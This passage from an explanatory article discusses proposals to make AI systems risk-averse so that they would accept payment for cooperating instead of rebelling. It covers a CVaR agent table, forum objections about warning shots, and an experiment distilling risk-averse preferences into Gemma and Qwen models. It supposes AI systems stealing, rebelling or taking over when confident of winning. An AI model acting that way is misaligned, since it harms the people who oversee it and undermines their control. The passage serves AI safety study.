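| Average of u, c = 0.01 | Cooperates | Cooperates |

When the chance of payment is 51%, the CVaR agent gets nothing in the worst 5% of cases, whichever option it chooses. The same flat tail stopped the agent in the Guarded Maze from learning.

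Thornley and MacAskill accept a wide range for c, because even an agent 10,000 times less cautious would cooperate for about $3.94 million. But an agent can also be too cautious. At c = 1, it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. The proposal also fails if the agent is more confident of winning than of being paid, as an extremely powerful agent might be.

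A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that this would remove warning shots, since only systems that expect to win would then rebel. The reply was that a system could be paid to reveal its bad intentions, which would warn people without the damage. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on *Risk-averse AIs* doubted that anything like current training would make a superintelligent system reliably risk-averse. One of the authors agreed that this was uncertain, but argued that risk-averse systems short of superintelligence could help align later ones.

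Dhoot and colleagues tested how well four current models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, learn from such training. They wrote short first-person descriptions of an agent with c = 0.01, such as a statement that extra money has steeply diminishing value for it. They then used a copy of the model with the description in its prompt as the teacher for a copy without it. They trained on open-ended situations and kept menus of gambles with stated probabilities for testing.

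The two Gemma models learned nearly all of their teachers' behaviour, but the two Qwen models learned much less on average. When the researchers changed the form of the questions, for example by hiding the gamble inside a larger task, the best Qwen versions made the intended choice in 90% and 95% of cases, while models trained directly on menus of gambles did so in 46% to 57%. The 90% and 95% figures come from the best of 12 descriptions for each model, so they overstate how well the method works. On the Gemma models, the menu-trained versions did as well or better. The larger Gemma model was also too cautious in every case near the point of indifference.

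All of these choices were hypothetical, so they don't show how the models would act with real resources. As a side effect, the training also made all four models prefer immediate rewards more strongly. That would complicate Thornley and MacAskill's suggestion to defer much of the payment until people are richer, because such an agent would put little value on wages paid years later.
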